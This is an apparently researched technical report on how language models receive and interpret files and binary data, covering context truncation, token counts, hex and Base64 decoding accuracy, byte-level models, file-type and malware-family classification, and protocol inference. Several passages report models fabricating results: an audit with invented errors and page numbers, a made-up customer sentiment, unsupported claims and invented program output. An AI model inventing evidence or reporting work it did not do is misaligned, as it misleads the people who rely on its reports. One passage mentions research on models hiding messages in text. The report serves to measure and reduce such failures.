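A model may receive only part of a long file. According to OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT Enterprise, written for models with a 128,000-token context window, only the first 110,000 tokens of a long document go directly to the model. The rest goes into a search index, from which the model receives only the passages that a search returns. With several documents, the system splits half of the 110,000 tokens evenly and the other half in proportion to how much of each document remains. Ten reports of 50,000 tokens would each get 11,000 tokens, or 22% of their text. A model asked whether a report ever mentions a particular defect could answer "no" without having read most of it.

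In OpenAI's developer API, a request that exceeds the context window fails with an error by default. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the service instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation, which may be where the user attached the file.

*Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a pipeline that saves a file for each document, listing every chunk of text and whether the model received it. But before creating this list, the pipeline deletes as boilerplate any line that appears on more than 60% of pages, which could include a safety limit in a footer.

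Losing the input can have severe consequences. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches, and 4 of 144 in large batches.

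In the large batches, the model reported errors that weren't in any of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers and supposed original wording for each one. The invented errors matched the style of the planted phrases, so they may have looked convincing to someone who knew what the researchers had planted. Searching the papers for each reported phrase would have shown which ones were invented.

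Parekh and colleagues present this as a collapse in performance as batches grow, but one of the "small" batches contained seven papers and the "large" batches contained eight each. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in that seven-paper batch. One extra paper is unlikely to have caused the collapse, unless earlier batches were still taking up space in the same conversation.

The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate overload from failed retrieval. Failed retrieval fits these numbers at least as well as overload does. With only one run per condition, the result is good evidence that a model can fabricate an entire audit, but weak evidence about how many documents it can handle. A log of the fetches and their token counts would have helped separate the two explanations, since eight full papers should take up tens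 of thousands of tokens.

### What token counts show

Token counts are the closest thing to a record of what entered the context. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* explains how to get a count before sending a request and another with the response. Google's cloud API also breaks down the input count by type, such as text, image and video. If a request should contain a picture but the count shows no image tokens, the picture may not have reached the model.

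The token count can be incomplete. In the forum thread *Gemini-3-flash-preview not returning prompt audio tokens in usage metadata*, a user found that the metadata for this model listed no audio tokens for a video with a soundtrack, while the metadata for Gemini 2.5 Flash listed them for the same file. A normal count also doesn't identify the content. On Claude, for example, any two pictures with the same dimensions take the same number of tokens.

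### A checklist and a request format

1. Find the file in the logged request, and look for errors and retries.
2. Compare the assigned type with the magic number, and look up how the product handled that type on that date.
3. Save the extracted text or tool output, and compare it with the file in its own application or a hex viewer.
4. Check whether the end of the file arrived, and whether the model received the whole text or only search results.
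5. Compare the text and image token counts with what the content should take.

The request can also make the model state what it received before interpreting it:

```
First report what you received:
input_status: RECEIVED, PARTIAL or NOT RECEIVED
form: image, extracted text, hex, Base64 or tool output
sample: copy the line at [position] exactly
gaps: anything cut off, redacted or unreadable
Then answer from this material only. If it does not contain
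the answer, write "cannot tell from the input".
```

The status line is adapted from one that Sethi and colleagues tested. Requiring the model to write OK or FAILED before answering cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) supports the last instruction. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the points that its source material didn't cover, and one sentence telling it to stay within the material reduced that to zero.

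Every required field also needs an option for missing evidence. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials when it had to pick from a fixed list with no such option. The model invented no customer quotes in 20 trials with a free-text field, where it could write a disclaimer.

A model's statement about its input covers only what reached it. A model that receives the pump manual without its footer can truthfully answer "RECEIVED" and list no gaps. The sample line can also mislead if the model can predict its content. A model can produce the first 16 bytes of any PNG without reading the file, so the user should choose a position in the compressed data and compare the copied bytes with the file.

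The status line is more trustworthy when it says FAILED than when it says OK. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, more than 99.6% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while almost half of the replies that omitted the line contained fabricated values. But every tool result in that benchmark was unusable, so the tests couldn't measure how often the model would reject good data or how far to trust an "OK". The saved extraction and the token counts are better evidence that the input arrived.

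## Choosing the form in which the model sees the bytes

A user can paste a file's bytes into the prompt as hex or Base64, choose a model trained on raw bytes, or let the model run code on the file. These options differ mainly in how much exact computation the model must do itself.

### What tokenizers do to hex and Base64

Hex takes two characters per byte, or three with a space after each byte, while Base64 takes about 4/3. A 100,000-byte program therefore takes 200,000 characters in hex without spaces and 133,336 in Base64. That program is small for an executable file; *Binary BPE* (2025), which introduces tokenizers for such files, gives their size range as 100 KB to 100 MB.

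The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, which merges character sequences that were common in its training text. Binary data encoded as text contains few of these sequences, so its tokens tend to be short. At an average of two characters per token, a 100,000-byte program would take 100,000 tokens in hex and about 67,000 in Base64.

Token boundaries can also fall in the middle of a byte. For example, the bytes 10 00 become 1000 when written without a space. *BlockBPE* (2025), a paper on faster tokenization, uses the number 1000 as an example. The standard method splits it into "100" and "0", which would divide the second byte, while the faster method splits it into "10" and "00", which would match the bytes by coincidence. Many tokenizers also separate digits from letters, so 4E47 may become "4", "E" and "47". The same byte can therefore be tokenized differently depending on its neighbors.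 Spaces between bytes prevent most of this but make the text longer.

Base64 mixes neighboring bytes before the tokenizer even starts. A PNG begins with the bytes 89 50 4E, which in binary are

`10001001 01010000 01001110`

Base64 cuts these 24 bits into groups of six instead of eight:

`100010 010101 000001 001110`

The groups have the values 34, 21, 1 and 14. The encoder looks up each value in an alphabet that runs A to Z (0 to 25), a to z (26 to 51), 0 to 9 (52 to 61), then + and / (62 and 63). This gives `iVBO`, which begins every Base64-encoded PNG. The second letter, V, combines the last two bits of the first byte with the first four bits of the second.

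The fields a user asks about get mixed in the same way. In the 640-by-480 header from the start of this report, the last two bytes of the width share the group `AoAA` with the first byte of the height. If the picture were 641 pixels wide, the group would be `AoEA`. In hex, the same change turns 80 into 81, which is much easier for a person to check.

### How accurately models decode without tools

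Models decode short messages well. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied messages that models hide in ordinary text. As a control, they gave three small commercial models texts that openly contained the message as a Base64 or hex string.

| Model (October 2026 test) | Base64 messages recovered, of 87 | Hex messages recovered, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 53 |
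| GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 55 |

Binary data is harder to decode than these natural-language messages, where a model that decodes most of a word can guess the rest. Tailor and colleagues also compared only the letters and ignored capitalization, so a wrong digit didn't count as an error. The hex and Base64 strings came from different texts, so the small gap between the columns isn't evidence that Base64 is easier.

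*Base64Bench*, posted online in October 2025, includes strings that can't be guessed. Models had to encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to private keys, without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with perfect answers on 75.9% of all tasks. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, reached 65.8%.

Accuracy fell steeply with length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters. It was the only model that had any success with strings of about 800 characters or more, and it decoded only one of 50 simulated private keys, which were about 1,700 characters long.

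A rough calculation shows why. If errors are independent across characters, 58% success over 130 characters implies 99.6% accuracy per character, since 0.58^(1/130) ≈ 0.996. At that rate, the chance of a perfect result is about 90% for 24 characters, 3.5% for 800 and 0.1% for 1,700. Real errors probably cluster, but the calculation fits the observed collapse well enough.

Many of the failed answers were almost correct. When the benchmark accepted answers that were at least 95% similar to the original, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 75.9% to 91.6%. A few wrong characters do little harm in a paragraph of English, but a single one makes a length field, an address or a key useless.

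The smallest models could handle some common words but not random strings, so they were probably recalling familiar encodings. A user who tests a model on "Hello World" may be testing its memory. The Sonnet results suggest that larger models carry out at least part of the algorithm. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones that reason before answering should handle longer strings. The exact percentages will go out of date sooner than the finding that accuracy falls with length, because any error rate above zero compounds as strings get longer.

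### Why decoding is not decompressing

Decoding hex or Base64 recovers only the file's bytes. In a PNG, a JPEG or a ZIP archive, most of those bytes are still compressed.

Base64 limits the damage from a wrong character, because each group of four characters is decoded separately. Compressed data usually has no fixed groups. Suppose a format writes the letters A, B, C and D as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The word BADAC becomes 1001110110. If a reader gets the second bit wrong, the string becomes 1101110110, which decodes to CDAC. The wrong bit turns BA into C and shifts every later letter one place earlier.

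Deflate, which PNG and most ZIP files use, also refers back to earlier output, so a later reference may copy the mistake. In a PNG, the stored pixel differences can spread the error further. Ordinary software performs these steps exactly and can compare the result with a checksum. A model working without tools has to get every step right, and would have to calculate the checksum itself to check the result.

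In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on this kind of work. The inputs ranged from a few characters to several hundred, and the prompt could include the decoder's source code. The table shows how often QwQ-32B, the strongest model, decompressed the text exactly in at least one of five attempts. The last column gives its scores after further training on about 90 worked examples per method.

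| Method | How it compresses | As released | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length coding | Writes AAAA as "A, 4" | 53.2% | 76.5% |
| LZW | Replaces repeated strings with numbers | 12.6% | 62.5% |
| Huffman coding | Gives common symbols shorter codes | 7.9% | 35.0% |
| Arithmetic coding | Turns the whole text into one fraction | 2.3% | 30.8% |

The scores after training seem to come from very small test sets (30.8% would be 4 out of 13), so they show an improvement but not its exact size. Asking a model to criticize and revise its own answer helped in the first round but did little after that.

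Wrong answers were often partly right. QwQ-32B reproduced the original text exactly in 9% of single attempts at LZW decompression, but its answers averaged 45% similarity to the original. A user without the original would find it hard to tell which parts the model had decompressed and which it had filled in.

The strongest models of late 2026 can carry out much longer calculations than these open models. But deflate relies on Huffman codes, and a photograph can take millions of steps to decode. A model that understands the algorithm well enough to work through it step by step can write a program that decodes the data in a fraction of a second.

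Maveli and colleagues argue that tokenization doesn't explain the models' poor performance. Llama and Qwen models divide text differently, and both did badly. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B share a tokenizer and a size, yet QwQ, which was trained to reason, scored almost twice as high on arithmetic coding. This is good evidence that reasoning matters, but tokenization may still lower scores, since every model in the comparison used a tokenizer. Measuring that effect requires models that read bytes directly.

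### An experiment with JPEG bytes

In *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (2024), Pérez, Pardo and colleagues trained small language models on JPEG files, with one token per byte. JPEG is a demanding choice because the encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into frequency coefficients, rounds them, and writes them in variable-length codes that can start or end in the middle of a byte.

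The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels and came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The researchers saved them at nine quality settings and gave the models three kinds of task: recognizing properties of a file, finding and repairing a changed byte, and generating new files.

| Task | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
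|---|---|---|
| Name the quality setting | 100% | 100% |
| Name what the picture shows | 97.1% | 56.9% |
| The same, after training for that task | over 99% | over 74% |
| Find a changed byte on the first guess | 84.4% | 80.2% |
| Restore a changed byte, given its position | 76.1% | 77.7% |
| Generate a valid JPEG | 99% | 97% |

Naming the quality setting is the easiest of these tasks, because the header contains uncompressed tables that reveal it. Naming the picture's content is more impressive. The models did better than blind guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time, so they had learned to get information about the picture from compressed bytes.

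That is still far from describing a photograph. The models chose among ten classes, on files short enough to fit in hundreds of tokens, after training on tens of thousands of similar files. They could have relied on statistical regularities without reconstructing any pixels. Training can make some compressed bytes informative to a model, but these results don't justify trusting a general chat model's description of a JPEG from its hex dump.

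The experiment also shows that a file can open normally and still contain a wrong byte. To create the damaged files, Pérez and colleagues took ten pictures from each collection and changed one byte at a time, trying all 255 other values for each. An ordinary image library accepted 85% of the altered MNIST files and 82% of the altered CIFAR-10 files as valid.

Several members of the same group later found that dividing a file at the boundaries set by its format helps. Leon Alcazar, Soldan and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers from Compressed Representations*, split MP3 recordings into the format's frames, which last about 35 milliseconds each. Their model recognized 91.2% of spoken commands, close to the 92.6% for a model given the decoded sound. With one token per byte and no frames, accuracy was 7.8%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the byte version ran out of memory on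 full recordings and so received only 0.41 seconds of each one-second clip.

JPEG was less convenient because it doesn't mark the boundaries between its blocks, and finding them exactly requires partial decompression. The researchers used approximate boundaries and reached up to 95.8% on MNIST.

Their work also illustrates that compressed bytes correspond only loosely to content. When they saved the same sound at 20 and at 32 kilobits per second, about 90% of the byte values differed, although a listener would barely notice the difference.

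### Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Byte-level models avoid uneven token cuts by treating each byte as a separate unit, which makes the input several times longer. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) divides these models into those that process the full sequence with mechanisms that need less computation and those that first group bytes into chunks.

The Byte Latent Transformer, which *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) builds on, uses a small auxiliary model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. It groups predictable bytes into long chunks and unpredictable ones into short chunks, averaging about four bytes. Compressed data is unpredictable almost everywhere, so this design would probably save little on it. H-Net learns where to place the chunk boundaries as part of its training. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free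 Hierarchical Model* (2026), it can repeat the chunking, so two rounds that each shorten the sequence threefold shorten it about ninefold.

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) compared byte and token models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters in words, every byte model scored above 99%, while the token models' scores rose with size from 69.9% to 80.8%. The smallest byte model beat a token model 15 times as large, so the extra computation byte models use to process longer sequences is unlikely to explain the gap. Tokenization seems to hinder work on individual characters, even if it isn't the main obstacle to decompression.

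The price is computation. At equal size, the byte models predicted text better, but at equal computing cost the token models did.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, found a way to reduce this disadvantage. They trained models on computer code, with 90% of the samples in tokens and 10% in raw bytes, and then ran them on bytes alone. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 30.5% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 29.3% for a model that used only tokens and 24.4% for one trained only on bytes.

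Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the tokens with the output of gzip, a compression program that uses deflate. Every mixture that included gzip did worse than raw bytes alone. Small edits to the original text changed the gzip output drastically, and the trained models couldn't sensibly continue a partial gzip stream, so they had apparently not learned the compression scheme. These models were small, at 1.5 billion parameters, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will learn deflate just from seeing enough of it.

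In most of this research, "bytes" means the bytes of ordinary text or code. A model can be very good at spelling without having learned what an executable's section table means. Störtz and colleagues did train their CrowdStrike model on executables. Its special tokenizer uses only 0.51 to 0.57 tokens per byte, but a 100 MB program would still take more than 50 million tokens.

### Running code on the file

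A model with a code tool can leave the exact work to ordinary software. The following Python program reads the signature and dimensions of a PNG:

```
import struct
data = open("picture.png", "rb").read()
print(data[:8].hex(), struct.unpack(">II", data[16:24]))
```

For the example header, it prints `89504e470d0a1a0a (640, 480)`. The file's length barely matters, because only the output enters the context window. A few more lines of code could decompress the pixels and save them in a format that the model's image encoder accepts.

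The program can also contain mistakes. If the model writes `<` instead of `>`, for example, Python reads the dimensions in the wrong byte order. But a reviewer can inspect the code, run it again and get the same result, which isn't possible with a calculation inside the model.

The tool can be simple. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for finding signs of an attack in malicious scripts, gives models functions that decode Base64, hex and several other notations. The functions can't execute the script, read other files or open a network connection. These limits suit suspicious files, which the code should read but never run. The prompt requires the model to call the functions before answering and to "cite the exact tool output".

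Code that a model writes but doesn't run is no help, and models can invent results that look like real output. The idea for *Base64Bench* came from such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a fictional transcript that included a program to encode some credentials, followed by the program's supposed output, but the program had never run. When decoded, the output had the correct field names, timestamp and long identifier, but many errors in the random network key. This is worse than obvious nonsense because the parts a reader can easily check are right, while the key is wrong.

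### Which form to use

Giving the model raw bytes is enough when the answer lies in a few dozen uncompressed bytes at a known position, such as a magic number, an image's width or a short string. Hex is usually the better notation, with a space after each byte and the position at the start of each line. Base64 is shorter but mainly useful when a program will decode it. The user should still check the value the model reports, which takes seconds for a field this short.

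Extracting the structure first makes sense when the question is about how a file is organized, or when the relevant parts are scattered through a file too long to paste. A conventional parser can list a program's sections, imported functions and strings, and a disassembler or decompiler can turn its code into assembly or pseudo-C.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) supports this rule with tests on 184,103 Windows programs. MalConv, a malware detector that reads raw bytes, caught 99.9% of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But when its training data left out harmless programs built with Microsoft's compiler, it could not catch any malware without raising false alarms on more than 1% of harmless files. A detector that used structural features still caught 99.2%. Structure can also mislead, as it did on macOS, where a detector that relied on file headers fell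 from nearly perfect to little better than chance when the malware stopped using one file layout.

The model should run code when the answer depends on decompression, decryption with a known key, a checksum, a count, or an exact value longer than a few dozen bytes. It should also run code before claiming that something is absent, such as "this file contains no web addresses", because that requires searching the whole file, including its compressed parts. It should include the code and its actual output with the answer. If the model has no tool that can do the work, it should answer "cannot tell from the input".

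## Identifying a file or a malware family from its bytes

Identifying an unknown file's format is the simplest task, and small conventional programs do it well. Naming its malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code or authors, is much harder. In June 2026, Störtz and colleagues tested language models on both tasks in CrowdStrike's Large Byte Model study. Models they had trained on bytes beat general models by a wide margin, but working out how much either kind actually read takes some arithmetic.

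### Small classifiers for file formats

The standard Unix tool `file` compares a file's bytes with a list of magic numbers. This works well for binary formats, but Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) warn in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* that an attacker can defeat it by changing those bytes. A match doesn't prove the file's type either. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magika* that every Windows program begins with the letters MZ, but a text file might too.

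Google's file-type classifier, Magika, is a neural network of about 1 MB. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so it doesn't depend on the magic number alone. On 1.2 million test files in 113 formats, it reached an average F1 of 99%, compared with 88% for the best older tool. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), the newer version covers more than 200 formats and processes nearly 1,000 files per second on a laptop.

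These classifiers can also abstain. Magika's developers included random bytes labeled "unknown" in its training data, which did not reduce its accuracy. LABELER, Nandan and colleagues' classifier for text files, outputs "unknown" if no format gets a probability above 0.5.

A perfect score may only show that a classifier recognizes headers. Kishore (2026), in *pico-type*, trained a tiny classifier partly on artificial files with the headers of 22 binary formats. The classifier then identified 100% of similar artificial files, whose headers are enough to reveal the format. Source code has no such headers. A version trained only on artificial code recognized the language of 3.0% of real source files, and adding real code to the training data raised that to 60.3%.

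### How CrowdStrike trained its models

Störtz and colleagues added 5,120 learned tokens to two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so that the models could take in machine code and still answer in English. The tokens stand for sequences of bytes.

The real-world dataset contains 631,759 programs, of which 43% are malicious, 33% benign and 24% adware. The training bytes came only from executable sections, which hold a program's machine code, so they exclude the header and its magic number.

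The researchers also made synthetic data by compiling open-source projects such as OpenSSL and curl. They gave a language model chunks of the source code with the matching assembly and had it describe what each chunk did, so that the compiled bytes had English descriptions. They compiled the code without optimization, so the result probably looks more regular than most released software.

The tests asked for basic file information (such as the format and processor), a label (such as malicious or benign) and the malware family.

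| Model | File information | Label (F1) | Malware family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, as released | 6% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on real programs | 89% | 81% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, with synthetic data added | 98% | 82% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real programs | 96% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with synthetic data added | 96% | 89% | 69% |
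| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 63% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 69% | 48% |

The two headline results, 98% on file information and 69% on malware families, come from different models. Störtz and colleagues think Llama did better on families because its context is four times as long. The synthetic descriptions covered ordinary software, but they still helped both models name malware families.

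The models also needed at least a few hundred training examples of a family to recognize it reliably, so the 69% accuracy doesn't apply to rare or new families.

### What the general models read

Störtz and colleagues write that language models "cannot process raw byte representations and answer questions about them". The two untrained models' scores are too low to measure whether the models can read bytes, because a model that replied "32-bit Windows program" every time should have scored far above 6%. Llama-3.1-8B often gave no usable answer. When asked for basic information about one file, it said only that the file was binary, and when asked for a malware family, it returned nothing.

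A form of training that takes less compute didn't fix this. The researchers adjusted 115 million of Llama's parameters on 60 billion tokens without the new byte vocabulary, and the resulting model scored 39% on file information and 3% on malware families. That supports their view that a model needs suitable tokens to learn machine code well. But the adjustment was also much smaller than their full training, so the difference in tokens may not explain the whole gap.

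The larger general models named about half of the families correctly, which counts against the claim as worded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's sample replies suggest that it relied partly on readable names in the files. For one Windows program, it gave the format, the processor and two names from inside the file, `Happy.exe` and `Implosions.exe`. For another, it listed keylogging, screenshots and webcam capture, and cited function names such as `kbHook_KeyDown`, `SendScreen_Tick` and `Sendwebcam_Tick`.

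Sonnet must have read some of the data, because a model could hardly guess the name `Implosions.exe`. However, the evidence it cited was readable text, and a function name is only the programmer's label. The name `Sendwebcam_Tick` is a good reason to look for webcam capture, but confirming it requires reading the function's code.

Mistral-7B, as released, suggested Emotet, a family of Windows malware, for two different files, one of which was a Linux program from the XorDDoS family. The evidence in its answer was the sequence `ec89c35589e581ec`. Five of those eight bytes, 55 89 E5 81 EC, set up working memory at the start of many ordinary 32-bit functions, so they don't point to any family. The answer also included the claim that the file contained the word "Emotet", which a text search could quickly check.

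Sonnet also misidentified the same Linux program, calling it Mirai. Mirai is at least Linux malware, and it is very well known, so Sonnet may have recognized the Linux format and guessed the family from its prior.

It isn't clear which parts of the files the general models received. The researchers reported only that they submitted each sample with "a task-specific prompt". Mistral-7B's answer included the opening bytes 4D 5A 90 00, which belong to a Windows file's header and lie outside the executable sections. This suggests that the input started at the beginning of the file, but those bytes are so common that the model could have reproduced them from its training data. The function names in Sonnet's answers don't settle the question either, because Sonnet described both Windows programs as .NET software, which normally stores such names in the same section as its code.

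Mistral-7B can't have received all of a large program. Its context of 32,000 tokens holds about 32 KB at two hex digits per token, and its output gave the size of one file as 1.1 MB. If the general models did receive headers, they could identify the file format more easily than the CrowdStrike models, which had learned from executable sections alone.

### How well a constant answer would do

A high score is informative only if it beats the score of a model that ignores the file. The composition of the real-world dataset gives a rough idea of what such a model could score.

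| Question | Most common answer | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Format | PE, the Windows program format | 81.7% |
| Bit width | 32-bit | 98.7% |
| Processor | 32-bit Intel | 94.4% |
| Malware family, where the file has one | XorDDoS | 17.2% |

The processor figure combines three spellings of the same type, "i386", "Intel 80386" and "386". The 1.3% of files that are not 32-bit are 16-bit, so the real-world dataset has no 64-bit programs. That is odd for 2026, when most desktop software is 64-bit.

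A model that always answered "32-bit Windows program" would be right about 81% of the time, because the share of files that are both 32-bit and Windows programs must be between 80.4% (81.7 + 98.7 − 100) and 81.7%. The three general models scored 74%, 77% and 81%.

This comparison is only approximate, partly because the general models were tested on 400 files, half malware and half benign. XorDDoS and Mirai, both Linux malware families, account for 67,667 of the dataset's 97,708 Linux programs. If the 400 files otherwise resemble the dataset, reweighting the dataset to half malware and half benign gives a Windows share between 76% and 88%, so always answering "Windows" would still be competitive.

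The scoring matters more because the published accuracies are weighted, and a model that always names the most common class scores higher when common classes count for more. If the weights made Windows, Linux and Apple programs count equally, a model that always answered "Windows" would score only 33% on identifying the file format.

Störtz and colleagues also matched answers permissively. They accepted a reply about file information or the label if it was at least 45% similar to the reference. They measured similarity with a function that compares the sets of words in two texts and ignores order and repetition. In an example from SeatGeek's documentation, *Fuzzy string matching in python*, the function scores "fuzzy was a bear" and "fuzzy fuzzy was a bear" as 100% similar.

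Suppose the reference is "32-bit Windows PE" and the model answers "64-bit Windows PE". The function finds the shared words "bit pe windows", which take 14 characters with spaces, and compares them with the full answer, which takes 17. The similarity is 2 × 14 / (14 + 17), or 90%, so the wrong answer passes easily. A reply that includes every word of the reference scores 100%, whatever else it contains.

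The threshold can also reject correct answers. Störtz and colleagues give "Windows x86 32-bit" and "Win32" as equivalent, but they share no words, and the function scores them as only 26% similar. So it is hard to know whether the matching helped or hurt the general models overall.

The label scores also need to be compared with the score from always answering "malicious". In a sample that is half malware, that strategy has a precision of 50% and finds every malicious file. If the researchers calculated F1 for the malicious class, it would score 67%, more than Nemotron's 63% and close to Maverick's 69%.

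The family scores are better evidence that the models read the bytes. A malware analyst graded the answers by hand, and always answering "XorDDoS" would be right for only about 17 to 20% of the malware. With about 200 malware files, a score of 50% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the differences among the three general models are not meaningful. All three still score far higher than always answering "XorDDoS" would.

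The best CrowdStrike model scored 98% on file information, which is also well above the 81% it would get by always giving the same answer. It had no headers to learn from, so it must have learned differences in the code itself, such as the patterns that different compilers produce.

The general models had therefore read something that helped them identify malware, contrary to the paper's broad claim. Their file-information scores give little reason to think they also understood machine code. All three are now well behind the best models, so their exact scores aren't reliable estimates of how the best models would perform.

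### Text inside the file as a shortcut

A model may be able to name a malware family without understanding any machine code. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested this with about 600 malicious programs for Windows and Linux. He extracted different kinds of information from each program, removed the family names from the text, and trained a simple statistical classifier on each kind.

| Information available | Windows families named correctly | Linux families named correctly |
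|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common family) | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Names of imported functions | 30.0% | 48.0% |
| File size, entropy, processor and similar facts | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| Embedded strings | 56.0% | 80.7% |
| All the extracted text | 59.7% | 82.1% |

The strings alone did almost as well as everything together, although the first and third rows come from slightly smaller sets of files than the others. This shows that a model could reach 50% on some collections by relying on strings, but it doesn't prove that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in the CrowdStrike test.

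Choi also had six language models write claims about each program's behavior and trained the same kind of classifier on those claims. The classifier named 44 to 58% of the Windows families correctly, compared with 61% when it used the extracted text that the models had worked from. The claims had lost some of the information that identified the family.

An answer based on strings is still grounded, since different strings would have led to a different answer. Human analysts use strings too, but relying on them is risky because a malware author can hide, remove or fake them without changing what the program does. Swapping the strings of two programs while keeping their code the same would show whether a model's answer depends on the strings or the code.

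Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found strings less useful in *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs*. They searched 4,347 samples from 67 families for strings that occur in only one family, and their best method named 40% of the families correctly. Some malware decrypts its strings only while it runs, so ordinary extraction misses them. Adding strings from the running program's memory improved accuracy by up to 400%.

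The final step in that method compared numerical representations of the strings. When the researchers replaced this comparison with a language model they had trained for the task, accuracy fell to 37%, partly because the model struggled with unreadable strings.

Models can also use shortcuts to judge whether a program is malicious. In Choi's collection, 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs for Intel processors were malicious, compared with 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. A classifier given only the processor type reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and benign files) of 86.9% on Windows programs. Given four more facts, such as file size and whether the program had a digital signature, it reached 93.6%. The six language models averaged 92.4% when given extracted headers, function names and strings.

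The language models clearly had useful evidence beyond those five facts. Unlike the classifier, they had no training on this collection, but on the 300 Windows and Linux programs where the classifier was least certain, they scored between 84.0% and 94.0% while its accuracy fell to 71.0%. Choi warns that the other evidence may have included product names, publishers and strings.

Duplicates can inflate malware scores too. Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Bytes*, examined 1.9 million malicious Windows programs from a public collection and found only 720,000 distinct versions of the executable code. If copies of the same code are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorizing them.

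Kurlandski and colleagues trained a byte-based classifier with and without these duplicates. Removing them barely affected its ability to distinguish malware from harmless files, but its balanced accuracy at identifying families fell from 59.2% to 40.7%. Assessing a family classifier therefore requires knowing how its developers removed duplicates. Comparing file hashes misses some duplicates, because files with identical code can differ elsewhere.

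### The scrambled-instruction test

Störtz and colleagues also tested whether a model assigns lower probability to scrambled, invalid machine code than to valid code. File names, common formats and well-known malware families are of little help in this test.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a sequence of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

PP = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the earlier ones. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. At one hundredth, it is 100.

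A 32-bit function usually opens with the bytes 55 8B EC. If they are reversed to EC 8B 55, a processor would treat EC as an instruction to read from a hardware port, which ordinary programs almost never do. A model that has learned how code normally looks should give EC a low probability at the start of a function.

The researchers calculated perplexity for many valid and invalid sequences and compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Before training, the divergence was 0.27 for Mistral and 0.40 for Llama, so the models barely distinguished valid code from invalid code. Training on real programs raised it to 4.37 for Mistral and 10.23 for Llama, and with the synthetic data it reached 8.11 and 12.49.

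This is good evidence that the models learned regularities in machine code, but it doesn't show that they learned what the code does. A model can learn which bytes usually follow one another without learning their effect.

In another test, the models had to pick the odd one out among four options involving opcodes, the parts of instructions that specify the operation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fully trained Mistral scored 41%, and Llama scored 28%, slightly less than before its training. Llama was better at separating valid from invalid code by perplexity, but it did little better than guessing when asked directly about instructions. Störtz and colleagues suggest that shorter contexts make such low-level patterns easier to learn.

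### Inferring the format of network messages

Programs also exchange binary messages, and analysts often have to work out an undocumented format from examples. They need to find where each field begins and ends, and then what it means. A message might contain a two-byte command, a one-byte length and then as many bytes of data as the length specifies.

In *SEMPRE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first gave this task to OpenAI's o3 without any other tools. On 179 messages from four well-known protocols, its F1 for finding fields was 0.69 for Modbus, a simple industrial protocol, and below 0.50 for the other three. The model invented fields and labeled similar messages inconsistently. The three lower-scoring protocols included DNS and FTP, which are among the best documented on the internet, so general knowledge of a format wasn't enough to divide a particular message into fields.

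The full system uses the same model but also runs the program that receives the messages. It records which instructions use each byte. If the program always loads two bytes together and uses the result to decide how much more to read, those bytes are probably a length field. The model proposes field boundaries and meanings from this evidence, keeps the ones it rates as reliable, and revises the rest. The system reached an average F1 of 0.76 for finding fields, and none of the six existing tools exceeded 0.40. This test used a broader set of protocols than the first, so the gain over o3 alone can't be calculated exactly.

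A user without such a system can still check some of the model's claims against the bytes. If the model identifies a length field with the value 12, the data that field describes should be 12 units long, usually bytes. In a new message with data of a different length, the value should also be different.

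## Recovering source code from machine code

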